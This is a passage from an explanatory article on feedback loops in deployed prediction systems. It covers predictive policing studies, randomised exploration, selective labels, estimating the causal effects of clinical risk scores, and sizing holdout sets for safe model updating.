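Critics pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drugs because a health survey offered an independent check. She adds that the feedback result does not depend on their map of drug use, since it would arise even from representative starting data. That is right, but the result does depend on their assumption that patrols find 20% more crime where they go. Lum and Isaac showed what the algorithm would do under that assumption, but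 did not measure how much more crime Oakland's officers would have found.

### An urn that runs away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the amplification with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for one of two districts, and each ball for a crime recorded there. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and send their one officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

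With equal crime rates, this is the proportional rule from North and South. The average split stays where it started, but the split in a single city can end up far from that average. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 60 and 40, the final share for North will probably be between 50% and 70%. With 6 and 4, it could easily be anywhere from 30% to 86%. Chance differences in the early draws have a permanent effect on the share, and the true crime rates have no influence on where it settles.

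The proportional rule becomes unstable when the rates are unequal. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the second. Each visit there is more likely to find a crime, and each crime found leads to more visits.

The higher-crime district can take a very long time to dominate the records. If both districts start with 50 records and chance plays no part, it has 60% of the records when the total reaches about 7,200, and 90% only when the total passes a trillion. The loop is much faster if each version of the model learns only from the records gathered under the previous version. The ratio between the districts then grows by a tenth at each retraining, and the higher-crime district passes 90% after 24 rounds. Keeping old records, which steadied the ward alarm, also slows this loop, but it preserves any imbalance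 those records started with.

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model with figures from Lum and Isaac. One Oakland region had 609 past drug records and another had 7, but their estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Dividing patrols in proportion to drug use would send 61% of them to the first region. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model ended up sending all of them there.

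Their correction filters the findings before they reach the model. The system discards 90% of what police find in a district they go to 90% of the time, and 10% of what they find in one they go to 10% of the time. This keeps 2.4 of North's 6 findings and 2.4 of South's 4. It restores the balance as weighting does, but discards more than half the data. With the filter, the urn settled near the correct 61%. Ensign and colleagues also applied the filter to PredPol's algorithm without altering the algorithm. The forecasts, which had swung wildly from one simulated year to another without the filter, then moved around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

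Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they reach the police no matter where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports do not remove the loop entirely, but their formula suggests that the remaining error can be small. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, and equal weight on reports and patrol findings, the lower-crime district ends up with 46.4% of patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. Without reports, it ends up with none. This calculation assumes that people in both districts report crime equally reliably, which is often untrue.

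### What happened in real deployments

The best experimental evidence against the algorithm causing racial bias comes from Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas. A random draw determined whether the algorithm or a human analyst chose them, and the officers did not know which.

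The racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the algorithm's target areas were about double those inside the analysts' areas, but recorded crime was also higher there. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, says the company's founders conducted this research. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, several of the researchers behind an earlier paper on the Los Angeles trial had a financial stake in PredPol.

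The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts did, but it provides little evidence about the feedback loop. No division took part for more than eight months, and the two kinds of map alternated in the same streets, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both. The algorithm also learned from burglaries and car crime, which victims usually report, so the urn model predicts only weak amplification here. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, or offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

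The Markup examined 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 US jurisdictions. In the 11 that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in a forecast area were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. This analysis also found no sign of amplification, but almost no department would release records of how officers responded to the forecasts. If officers ignored the forecasts, the forecasts could not have affected the arrest data. The forecasts did fall most heavily on areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents, and resembled existing patterns of arrests. This would be expected of a model that reproduces the patterns in its records, even if it doesn't amplify them.

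Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) came closer to measuring the loop. She studied a US jurisdiction of over a million people where, in November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used to produce their PredPol maps. The software kept calculating the old target areas, but officers no longer saw them. Jabri could therefore compare places that appeared on the officers' maps with places of similar predicted risk that did not.

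Being on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. The direction of the feedback therefore depends on the type of crime, because patrols deter some robberies, which makes a targeted area look safer in later records, but also notice driving offences that would otherwise go unrecorded, which makes it look worse. PredPol's maps in this jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents, so any rise in those records could not directly affect the maps. Jabri also found that the patrols widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violent crime and traffic incidents, so extra police attention can harm people even when the model is not trained on the resulting records.

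Longer-run evidence still comes from simulation. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, ran PredPol's method and ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest, for 300 simulated days on real crime records from Baltimore. The hot-spot maps had feedback loops too. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven of the eight settings, and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol's bias grew faster and might overtake that of the hot-spot maps in a longer run. But in most settings, the gap in police presence changed fastest with hot-spot maps based on only a month of records. In some cases the bias led to more patrols in white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

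None of these studies followed a deployed model through years of retraining while recording where officers went, but data on officers' movements are now becoming available. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Police spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, and the disparity remained after they allowed for crime-driven demand for policing. Such data could help a developer estimate the chance that an officer was present, which is needed to calculate the weights, though the data do not show that software caused the disparity.

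### Looking at random

Weighting works only if every place has some chance of a visit. The rule that sends all patrols to North gives South no chance, and no weight can turn zero findings into ten. The simplest remedy is to send some patrols at random. If the police split 10 of their 100 patrols evenly between North and South and send the other 90 to North, North gets 95 and South gets 5. They find 9.5 and 0.5 offences a day on average. Dividing these by each place's share of patrols, 0.95 and 0.05, gives 10 for both places again.

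The estimate is right on average but varies widely, because South yields only one offence every two days and each counts as 20. A few extra finds in one week could make South look far more dangerous than North, so the police would need to collect weeks of findings before acting on the difference. Assigning more patrols at random would make the estimate steadier but leave fewer for the places the model ranks as most urgent.

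Inspectors can use the same method. A welfare office that scores claims, as Amsterdam tried to do with its applications, might score 100,000 a year and have staff to inspect 1,000. It could inspect the 900 with the highest scores and draw the other 100 by lottery from the remaining 99,100. Each of the 900 was certain to be inspected, so it has a weight of 1, while each lottery claim had a 1 in 991 chance, so it has a weight of 991. If 40% of the high-scoring claims and 5% of the lottery claims contain errors, the estimate for the whole caseload is 360 + 5 × 991, or about 5,300 claims with errors.

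The office gives up around 35 findings to learn this, assuming another 100 high-scoring claims would also have had a 40% error rate. The lottery also burdens the 95 claimants who did nothing wrong and still had to produce their papers. With only 100 cases, the margin of error around that 5% is about four percentage points either way, too wide to tell whether the model is missing errors in some smaller group. Several years of lotteries would narrow it, provided that claims do not change much in the meantime.

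A bank can do the same with blocked payments by letting a few through. Suppose its model would block 10,000 payments a month, and the bank releases 5% of them, or 500, at random. Of these, 150 turn out to be fraudulent and 350 genuine. Each released payment has a weight of 20, because one in 20 was released, so the bank estimates that 3,000 of the 10,000 were fraudulent and that without the releases it would have turned away 7,000 honest payments. It can add the 500 weighted cases to the ordinary payments and retrain on data that represent both the payments its model would block and those it would allow.

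The test lets through 150 frauds the bank could have stopped, which would cost $15,000 at $100 each. Releasing only 1% would reduce the cost to about $3,000, but the margin of error on the fraud rate would grow from four percentage points to nine. The bank could also vary the chance of release, releasing 20% of the payments just above its threshold and 1% of the most suspicious ones, then weighting them by 5 and 100. This concentrates the test where the model is least sure and limits the losses, but one unusual payment with a weight of 100 can then noticeably shift the next model. The bank has to store the chance of release with each payment, because it is hard to reconstruct later.

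A random release also changes what happens, since the thief gets the money. A holdout set in medicine is similar, because not acting may harm a patient's health.

### What weights cannot repair

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the positivity assumption, which requires everyone to have a non-zero chance of selection, is rarely reasonable under selective labels. Decision-makers find some cases so clear that they always decide them the same way. If judges never release defendants with a certain kind of charge, the developer cannot reweight the released defendants to represent that group. The developer has to arrange for some of the group to be released, rely on assumptions or admit that the model has no evidence about them.

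Even when every case has a chance of being recorded, the developer has to know that chance. The odds are known exactly in a lottery but not when a judge decides. She may release a defendant because his family came to court, which makes him more likely to return for trial but isn't in the data. Weights estimated from the recorded facts would then be wrong, and the model would be too optimistic about detained defendants who look similar in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives only a range of possible answers for this case. To get a single answer, it has to assume that selection was as good as random among people with the same recorded facts.

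Uneven reporting by the public is a different problem, because the police do not choose who calls them. Suppose North and South each have 100 burglaries a month, and residents report 60 in North and 30 in South. The records show twice as much burglary in North, and weighting by patrols does not correct the difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail when reports do not track true crime rates. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. The model in it used only victims' reports and predicted fewer hot spots in districts where people reported less, regardless of actual crime.

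A survey of victims could supply the missing reporting rates. Dividing North's 60 reports by 0.6 and South's 30 by 0.3 gives 100 burglaries in each. The survey has to cover each district separately, since dividing both figures by one national rate would leave the ratio at two to one. It also has to be repeated. Lum and Isaac point out that reporting depends partly on how much a community trusts the police. If heavy patrols reduce that trust, the system will also change the reporting rates.

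## Measuring what the system itself has caused

A hospital could record every patient's outcome without error and still not know how many of them its alarm had changed. The usual check on a deployed model compares its scores with those outcomes. That comparison measures accuracy, which can rise or fall whether the system is helping or hurting patients.

### When accuracy and benefit part ways

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, proves this in a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, one outcome and one feature that divides the patients into two groups. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose score is above a threshold, so care changes for exactly one of the two groups.

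In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats only the patients who do not benefit.

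The table illustrates this with invented figures for patient groups of equal size. The last column gives the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Survival, all | AUC |
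|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only (with the model) | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

One patient in ten dies who would otherwise have lived, yet the model appears to have improved. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 in this way, even though the treatment's effect was not extreme.

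A good ward alarm has the opposite problem. Suppose half the patients have a 30% risk of shock and the other half 10%. The alarm flags the first half, the team treats them, and their risk falls to 10%. The AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.50 because the two groups now have the same risk. A hospital that judged both systems by their accuracy would scrap this alarm and keep the radiotherapy rule.

In this setting, whether the AUC rises or falls does show whether a model helped, provided one knows whether doctors used to treat everyone or no one and whether a high score predicts a good or bad outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using this only to find out afterwards whether a model deployed without proper evaluation did harm. It would not work on most wards, because nurses there were already calling for help for some patients and not others.

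Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is no better a guide. The paper proves that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after release only if each group's treatment stays the same or changes in a way that doesn't affect the group's outcomes. If a supplier reports that its alarm's calibration has held up perfectly since release, the alarm is probably not preventing anything. Refitting can restore calibration, as it did for the ward's stable score of 0.278, but the refitted predictions then match outcomes that the score helped to cause.

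### Two effects to estimate

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, define two quantities that do bear on whether a system helps. With Y as the outcome, and E as its average over everyone the system covers, they are

deployment effect = E[Y if this version is in use] − E[Y if no system is in use]

retraining effect = E[Y if the new version is in use] − E[Y if the old version is in use]

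The deployment effect is the system's own effect, averaged over the population. Both formulas compare what would happen to the same people under two arrangements, so comparing last year with this year gives at best an approximation.

A hospital needs to know both the system's own effect and the retraining effect. On the ward with a baseline risk of 0.5 and a factor of 0.8, the first version's own effect was minus 40 percentage points and the second's was minus 8, so the retraining effect was plus 32 points. A manager who compared the second version only with having no alarm would correctly conclude that it helps, but would miss that the update had undone most of the benefit. In a simulation by Boeken and colleagues, deployment cut the average outcome by 0.47 and ordinary retraining raised it by 0.47, which cancelled the benefit.

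They also prove that neither effect can be calculated from one version's readings, scores and outcomes alone, no matter how many patients the records cover. Any estimate needs other data or further assumptions.

### Working back from the responses

One option is to record what staff did. An alarm affects a patient's blood pressure only through somebody's response, so for patients with the same readings who get the same response, it shouldn't matter whether an alarm prompted it. The hospital can then learn from current records how patients fare with and without the response, and weight those results by how often each would have occurred without the alarm.

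Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have the same readings. The team treats 900, of whom 90 go into shock, and does not reach the other 100, of whom 30 go into shock. The total is 120, or 12%. Before seeing each score, the nurse noted whether she would have called the team anyway, and for 400 patients she would have. Without the alarm, the expected number of shocks is

400 × 10% + 600 × 30% = 220

The baseline risk is therefore 22%, and the alarm itself lowers it by 10 percentage points. The baseline is lower than the 30% risk without treatment because nurses treat some patients without being prompted.

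Boeken and colleagues suggest asking the nurse what she intends to do before showing her the score. Her answer supplies the missing half of the comparison while the system stays on. The same approach works before release if one doctor sees the score and says what he would do, while a second, who hasn't seen it, decides the actual treatment. Stated intentions may differ from real decisions, though. A nurse who knows that a score is about to appear may think less carefully than if she had to decide alone.

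The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- The records contain every response through which the score affects the outcome. If the alarm also makes nurses check on a patient more often and nobody logs those checks, part of its effect is missing.
- No unrecorded fact influences both the response and the outcome. Suppose the 100 untreated patients were the ones who looked best at the bedside, and only 15 of them went into shock. The formula would then put the baseline risk at 13%, when the patients a nurse would have left alone without the alarm were on average sicker than that.
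- Each response that would occur without the system also occurs with it, among patients of every kind. If the team visits everyone the alarm flags, the records contain no untreated patients from whom to learn the 30%.

The third assumption conflicts with good practice, since the more reliably staff follow an alarm, the less its records reveal about what it does.

### Predicting the risk under each response

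A model can also estimate a person's risk under each possible response, which a clinician wants to know when choosing between them. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used British general-practice records of four million people to build several such models of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke.

One example is Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary prediction model estimates her risk at 15.3% if she does not take blood-pressure drugs and 17.7% if she does. The drugs lower risk, but doctors prescribe them to people who are at higher risk for reasons that the other data only partly capture, so the records associate taking the drugs with higher risk.

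The usual remedy is to fix the drug's effect in the model at the value found in randomised trials. This gives Jane sensible figures at her first visit. But if she takes the drugs and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120, the model lowers her predicted risk twice, once for taking the drugs and again for the lower blood pressure they produced. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by continuing to enter her blood pressure from before treatment.

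| Model | First visit, no drugs | First visit, drugs | Three months later, no drugs | Three months later, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 17.7% | | |
| Drug effect taken from trials | 17.3% | 12.8% | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| The same, with blood pressure from before treatment | 17.5% | 13.0% | 17.5% | 13.0% |

Double counting could do more harm on a ward than in a general practice, because the alarm may recalculate a patient's score every few minutes. When fluids raise her blood pressure, her score falls, and staff may then stop the fluids that are keeping her blood pressure up.

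Another of their models covers many responses at once by using the risk factors that each one changes. It puts Jane's current risk at 16.9%. Statins would lower that to 12.6%, drugs that brought her blood pressure down to 120 would lower it to 10.7%, and losing five points of body mass index would lower it to 15.2%. A school or a benefits office would find it harder to build such a model because it seldom has trials that measure the effect of each response.

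These figures are only as accurate as the imported effects, which are hard to check from the records. In their main validation, Sperrin and colleagues used the same effects they had built into the models to estimate the outcomes people would have had under other treatments, so a wrong effect could go unnoticed. They also tried a method that avoids this circularity, following people only while they stayed on a given treatment and reweighting them to represent everyone. The many-response model looked miscalibrated under this method, but the method also got the direction of the treatment effects wrong, which suggests that treated and untreated people differed in ways the records did not capture.

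The many-response model measures each change from the patient's first visit, so it has to keep the values from that visit. Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that retraining the model raises a question they have not settled. A new version may need a new starting point, and by then many patients will already be on treatment.

Measuring the system's own effect requires knowing how often the score changes the response, as well as the risk under each response. In the example of the 1,000 patients, treatment lowers the risk of shock by 20 percentage points, and the alarm raises the share treated from 40% to 90%. Half the patients are treated because of the alarm, so the alarm lowers the average risk by half of 20 points, or 10.

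### Randomising the rollout

A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster trial, which randomly decides which caregivers have access to the model. The difference in average outcomes between the patients of caregivers with and without access is the model's effect, including the effect of unrecorded responses. Randomising caregivers or whole wards makes more sense than randomising patients, because a nurse who has learned to recognise warning signs from the alarm may also use that knowledge with patients in the control group.

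Measuring the effect of alerts in a trial takes many patients. In the British hospital that Subbe and colleagues studied, deaths fell from 8.1% to 6.5% after the hospital introduced alerts. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would need about 4,200 patients in each group if their outcomes were independent. But patients on the same ward share staff and habits, so their outcomes tend to be similar. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of just 0.02 between them, the trial needs about five times as many patients (1 + 199 × 0.02), or around 21,000 in each group.

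A trial also tests one version of the system, used by staff with a certain amount of practice. After a retraining, its result applies to a version no longer in use. To measure the effect of retraining, the hospital would have to randomise wards between the old and new versions, and repeat this at the next update.

Perhaps for these reasons, such evidence is rare. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2020. Most evaluations took place before deployment, and hardly any after it.

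A hospital with trial data can learn more from it than one average effect. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) uses trial data to measure how well a model predicts what would happen without the intervention. The standard method tests the model only on the control group. Simply averaging the results from both groups can favour the wrong model, because it marks down a model that gives high scores to the people the intervention helps most.

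The method reweights the treated patients to resemble untreated ones. A treated patient whose estimated risk without the intervention is 30% counts as 0.3 of a patient who had the bad outcome and 0.7 of one who did not. A second calculation starts from the treated patients' actual outcomes and corrects for the intervention's estimated effect. The method averages the two results and combines the average with the result from the control group.

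They tested the reweighting method on data from a trial of 1,518 patients leaving a Michigan hospital, some of whom received a check-in phone call. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted unplanned readmissions better than the index it was using. The standard method needed more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that it did, and the reweighting method needed 200. Plain averaging needed about 500 even though it is biased, so needing fewer patients does not by itself show that a method is accurate. Their test on records of urinary infections provides better evidence, because laboratories had tested the bacteria against both of the drugs in question and the true answer was known. With up to 1,000 patients, reweighting ranked the models more accurately than using the control group alone, and plain averaging ranked them less accurately.

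The Michigan trial randomised the phone calls rather than the scores, so it can show which model better identifies patients who would return to hospital without a call. Using that model reduces readmissions only if the calls work for the patients it picks.

### Assigning scores at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing whether predictions influence outcomes before training a model. For each case, a coin toss decides whether the people who will act on the prediction see "yes" or "no". If the outcomes of the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, predictions influence outcomes in this setting. The coin toss is essential because the cases a real model labels "yes" already differ from those it labels "no".

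The formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the rates of the outcome after a "no" and after a "yes", and 3.84 is the cutoff of the usual 5% significance test. If a "yes" cuts shock from 30% to 10%, the formula gives about 31 patients in each group. If it cuts shock only to 28%, the formula gives nearly 4,000. These figures are optimistic, because at these sizes an average result only just reaches significance, and about half of such tests would miss the effect. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes roughly twice as many cases.

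Real effects can be far smaller. Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to data from a Japanese fashion site that had randomized the page position of recommended items for some visitors. They treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect in the men's section was so slight that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000 and 9% of samples of 10,000. Page position is only loosely comparable to a risk score.

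The simple version of the test compares overall averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. On a ward, a high score may lead staff to call a rescue team for one patient and start end-of-life care for another. If as many deaths are prevented as hastened, the averages match even though the score changed what happened to both patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that in such settings their test can show that predictions affect outcomes, but not that they have no effect. They also don't address outcomes that take a long time to appear, such as graduation, which a school would have to wait years to observe.

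A web shop can randomise its recommendations with little harm, but no hospital should tell staff at random that a very sick patient is safe. A hospital might randomise alerts only for patients whose scores fall close to the threshold, where clinicians are unsure whether a visit is worthwhile. This would be safer, but it would measure the effect of alerts only on those patients.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

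A threshold sometimes produces groups that are nearly as comparable as those produced by a coin toss. A patient with a score of 19.9% and one with 20.1% are almost equally ill, but the team visits only the second. If the rate of shock drops suddenly at 20%, and nothing else changes there, the alert is the likely cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, uses ordinary records without withholding the system from any patient.

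Staff don't always follow the alert, so the drop in shocks understates what a visit achieves. Suppose the share of patients who get a visit rises from 20% to 80% at the threshold, and the rate of shock falls from 24% to 18%. The alert then prevents 6 shocks per 100 patients by causing 60 extra visits, so each extra visit lowers the risk of shock by 6/60, or 10 percentage points.

The comparison fails if people can push a case across the threshold, for instance if a worried nurse repeats a measurement until the alarm goes off. It also fails if another rule uses the same threshold. If staff can see the score itself, they may respond to a 19% nearly as strongly as to a 21%, and the jump will then measure only the alert's effect beyond that of seeing the score. Even a valid result applies only near the threshold. Patients at 60% may benefit much more from a visit than those at 20%, or may be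 too ill to benefit at all.

Measuring a system's effects also depends on recording how people respond to its predictions, as Wisconsin's experience shows. From 2012 to 2023, the state's Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which scored pupils on their risk of leaving school without graduating. The department maintains that the predictions can lead to help that keeps pupils in school. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response.

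In the Wisconsin data that Farina and Perdomo cite, the likelihood of graduation jumps at the system's cutoff. If nothing else changed there, the jump measures the warning's effect on pupils near the cutoff. Without records of the help those pupils received, no one can work out how much each extra intervention achieved. A weak effect could mean that schools ignored the warnings or that the help they gave did not work. The first problem would call for changes in how schools use the system, and better predictions would not fix the second. The jump also does not measure the warning's effect on the pupils at highest risk, who are far from the cutoff and whom an early warning system most needs to reach.

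The missing records also limit retraining, because without them a developer cannot tell a pupil the system misjudged from one who graduated because a teacher stepped in.

### Reading the effect off successive versions

Hardt offers a method that needs neither a comparison group nor a record of responses. It uses the changes between successive versions of the model. On the ward, the first three versions scored the patients at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.42. The score first changed by −0.4 and then by +0.32. In his model, each new score is the baseline plus the feedback times the previous score. Subtracting one score from the next removes the baseline, so the ratio of the two changes is the feedback:

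feedback = 0.32 / (−0.4) = −0.8

baseline = second score − feedback × first score = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5

If the developer uses a penalty δ, both results have to be multiplied by 1 + δ. The hospital now knows that the baseline risk is 0.5, although every patient has had an alarm under the last two versions. It can also calculate the stable score, 0.5/1.8 ≈ 0.278, without retraining a dozen more times.

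The calculation breaks down if the ward changes between versions. Suppose that while the second version is in use, the hospital begins admitting healthier patients and the baseline risk drops to 0.4. The share who go into shock is then 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.32, so the third score is 0.32 instead of 0.42. The second change is now +0.22, which combines two things:

+0.22 = (−0.8) × (−0.4) + (0.4 − 0.5)

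The first term is the feedback and the second is the drift in the baseline. A developer who sees only the scores cannot separate them. The formula gives a feedback of −0.55 and a baseline of 0.375, so it underestimates how well the alarm works. A change in how staff respond would add another term. A hospital that retrains once a year needs two years to collect three versions, and something else will very likely have changed in that time.

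A fourth version provides a partial check. Without drift, the next score is 0.164 and the new ratio is −0.256/0.32, or −0.8 again. In the example with healthier patients, the ratio goes from −0.55 to −0.8, a sign that something other than the alarm has changed. The check works only while the changes in the scores are large compared with the noise. By the fifteenth retraining, successive scores are less than two percentage points apart, and sampling error could produce almost any ratio.

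Drift matters less if the hospital runs two versions at the same time on randomly assigned wards, because a change in the patients would affect both groups of wards alike. Suppose half the wards use a version that scores these patients at 0.5 and half use one that scores them at 0.1. In the same month, 10% of these patients go into shock in the first group and 42% in the second. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in scores again gives −0.8.

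The baseline of 0.5 is still an extrapolation, because it assumes that the straight line through these two points continues down to a score of zero. It also assumes that a score of zero has the same effect as no score. A nurse who sees a zero may feel reassured and check on the patient less often than if no score appeared. The true baseline risk would then be lower than 0.5. To find out, the hospital would need to hide the score for some patients.

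## Keeping a group the system does not touch

If a hospital withholds the score for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout set, it can observe baseline risk instead of inferring it. The system either produces no score for these patients or produces one that nobody sees. Their doctors treat them as they would without the system, with every treatment still available. At the next retraining, the developer fits the new version to this group's records alone and deploys it for everyone else.

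Liley and colleagues suggested holdout sets as a way to avoid naive updating. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2023), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues then worked out how large a holdout set should be and when keeping one is worthwhile.

### Why untreated patients are no substitute

A hospital can't create a holdout set from its existing records by picking out patients who had a score but whom nobody treated, because baseline risk is the risk under ordinary care, which includes some treatment. In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged patients, the baseline risk was 22%, but 30% of the patients whom the team did not reach went into shock. A model fitted to those patients would overestimate the baseline by 8 percentage points. If staff had left them alone because they looked well, the model could underestimate it instead.

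Some holdout sets arise naturally. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention patients whose doctor chooses not to use the score. These patients can serve as a random group if they resemble other patients and their doctor treats them as most doctors would without a score. But a doctor who avoids new tools may well be unusual in other ways.

### Four ways to maintain a score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare four strategies over a long period in which baseline risk drifts.

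- **Holdout:** shortly before each update, the developer withholds the score from a random group and fits the next version to that group.
- **No update:** the first version stays in use throughout.
- **Naive update:** the developer refits the model on people whose scores staff have already seen.
- **Oracle:** an imaginary developer can observe what would have happened to a sample of people without a score, and doesn't have to withhold it from anyone. This is the standard against which they judge the others.

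In their model, each person without a score has a fixed cost, while each person with a score has a cost proportional to the squared difference between that score and their true baseline risk. They prove that if the system is never updated, or is updated naively, the total cost grows at least in proportion to the population.

The result for never updating holds because an old score is equally out of date however many people it covers. The proof for naive updating shows that some loss is unavoidable over any two consecutive periods. If the current version is accurate, staff use it to prevent many bad outcomes, and the next version is badly wrong because it is trained on the outcomes recorded after they stepped in. If the current version is inaccurate, people suffer from its errors now.

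In a large population, the holdout strategy does almost as well as the oracle if both update at the same fixed, sufficiently short intervals, with the ratio of their costs approaching one as the population grows. In the team's simulation, the cost of never updating rose as the baseline drifted, and the cost of naive updating rose dramatically. The holdout strategy's cost stayed low except for a brief spike at each update, when some people went without a score.

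All this assumes that a more accurate score leads to better outcomes. That assumption fails in the ECMO example, where doctors use an accurate forecast of death as a reason to withhold treatment. A holdout set would improve the forecast but would not correct the rule doctors use to decide who gets treatment.

### Choosing the size

Each person in the holdout set loses the benefit of the score, but a holdout set that is too small produces a poor model for everyone else. With N people in total and n of them held out, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

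total cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people.

Suppose there are 100,000 people and n of them are held out. Each held-out person loses 1 unit by going without the score, and each of the others loses 10/n units because of errors in the score. The total loss is then n + 1,000,000/n − 10 units.

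| People held out | Cost to them | Cost to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,990 | 2,490 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 657 | 2,157 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 10,090 |

The best size for the held-out group is 1,000 people. At that size, holding out one more person adds 1 unit of loss and reduces the loss to everyone else by about 1 unit in total. Holding out slightly too many people is safer than holding out too few, because a group that is 500 too small raises the total loss by 500 units, while one that is 500 too large raises it by only 167.

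The best size for the held-out group grows with the square root of the population, so larger populations need to hold out a smaller share. With 400,000 people, the best size in this example is 2,000, or 0.5% instead of 1%. With 1,000 people it is 100, or 10%, and with 100 people it is about a third of the population.

### Why the cost grows as N to the power 2/3

That calculation covers a single update. When the baseline drifts, the developer also has to decide how often to update. Let N be the number of people who pass through the system in a year, u the number of updates a year and n the size of each holdout set. Ignoring constants, the yearly cost has three parts:

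- u × n for the people who go without a score
- N/n for errors that come from training on a limited sample
- N/u for drift between updates

Larger holdout sets reduce the second part and more frequent updates reduce the third, but both increase the first. The sum is lowest when u and n both equal the cube root of N, which makes each part equal to N to the power 2/3. With a million people a year, that means 100 updates with 100 people held out each time, and each part is 10,000. With eight million, it means 200 updates with 200 people held out each time, and each part is 40,000, so the sum is four times as large for a population eight times as large.

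The exponent may be a little pessimistic. The proof allows the loss from drift to grow in proportion to the time since the last update. If the baseline moves steadily and the loss is proportional to the squared error, the loss grows with the square of that time, and the same balancing gives N to the power 3/5.

Few hospitals could update a model 100 times a year. If the update schedule is fixed, the total loss from drift grows in proportion to the population even with a holdout set, as it does for the oracle. The holdout set does remove the additional error from training on outcomes that the score has changed.

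### Ten thousand pregnancies

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to ASPRE, a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors don't give it to every pregnant woman.

The team imagines a population of five million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is about 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they judge to be at highest risk. The team estimates that if doctors had to choose without the score, that 10% would include only about 20% of future cases.

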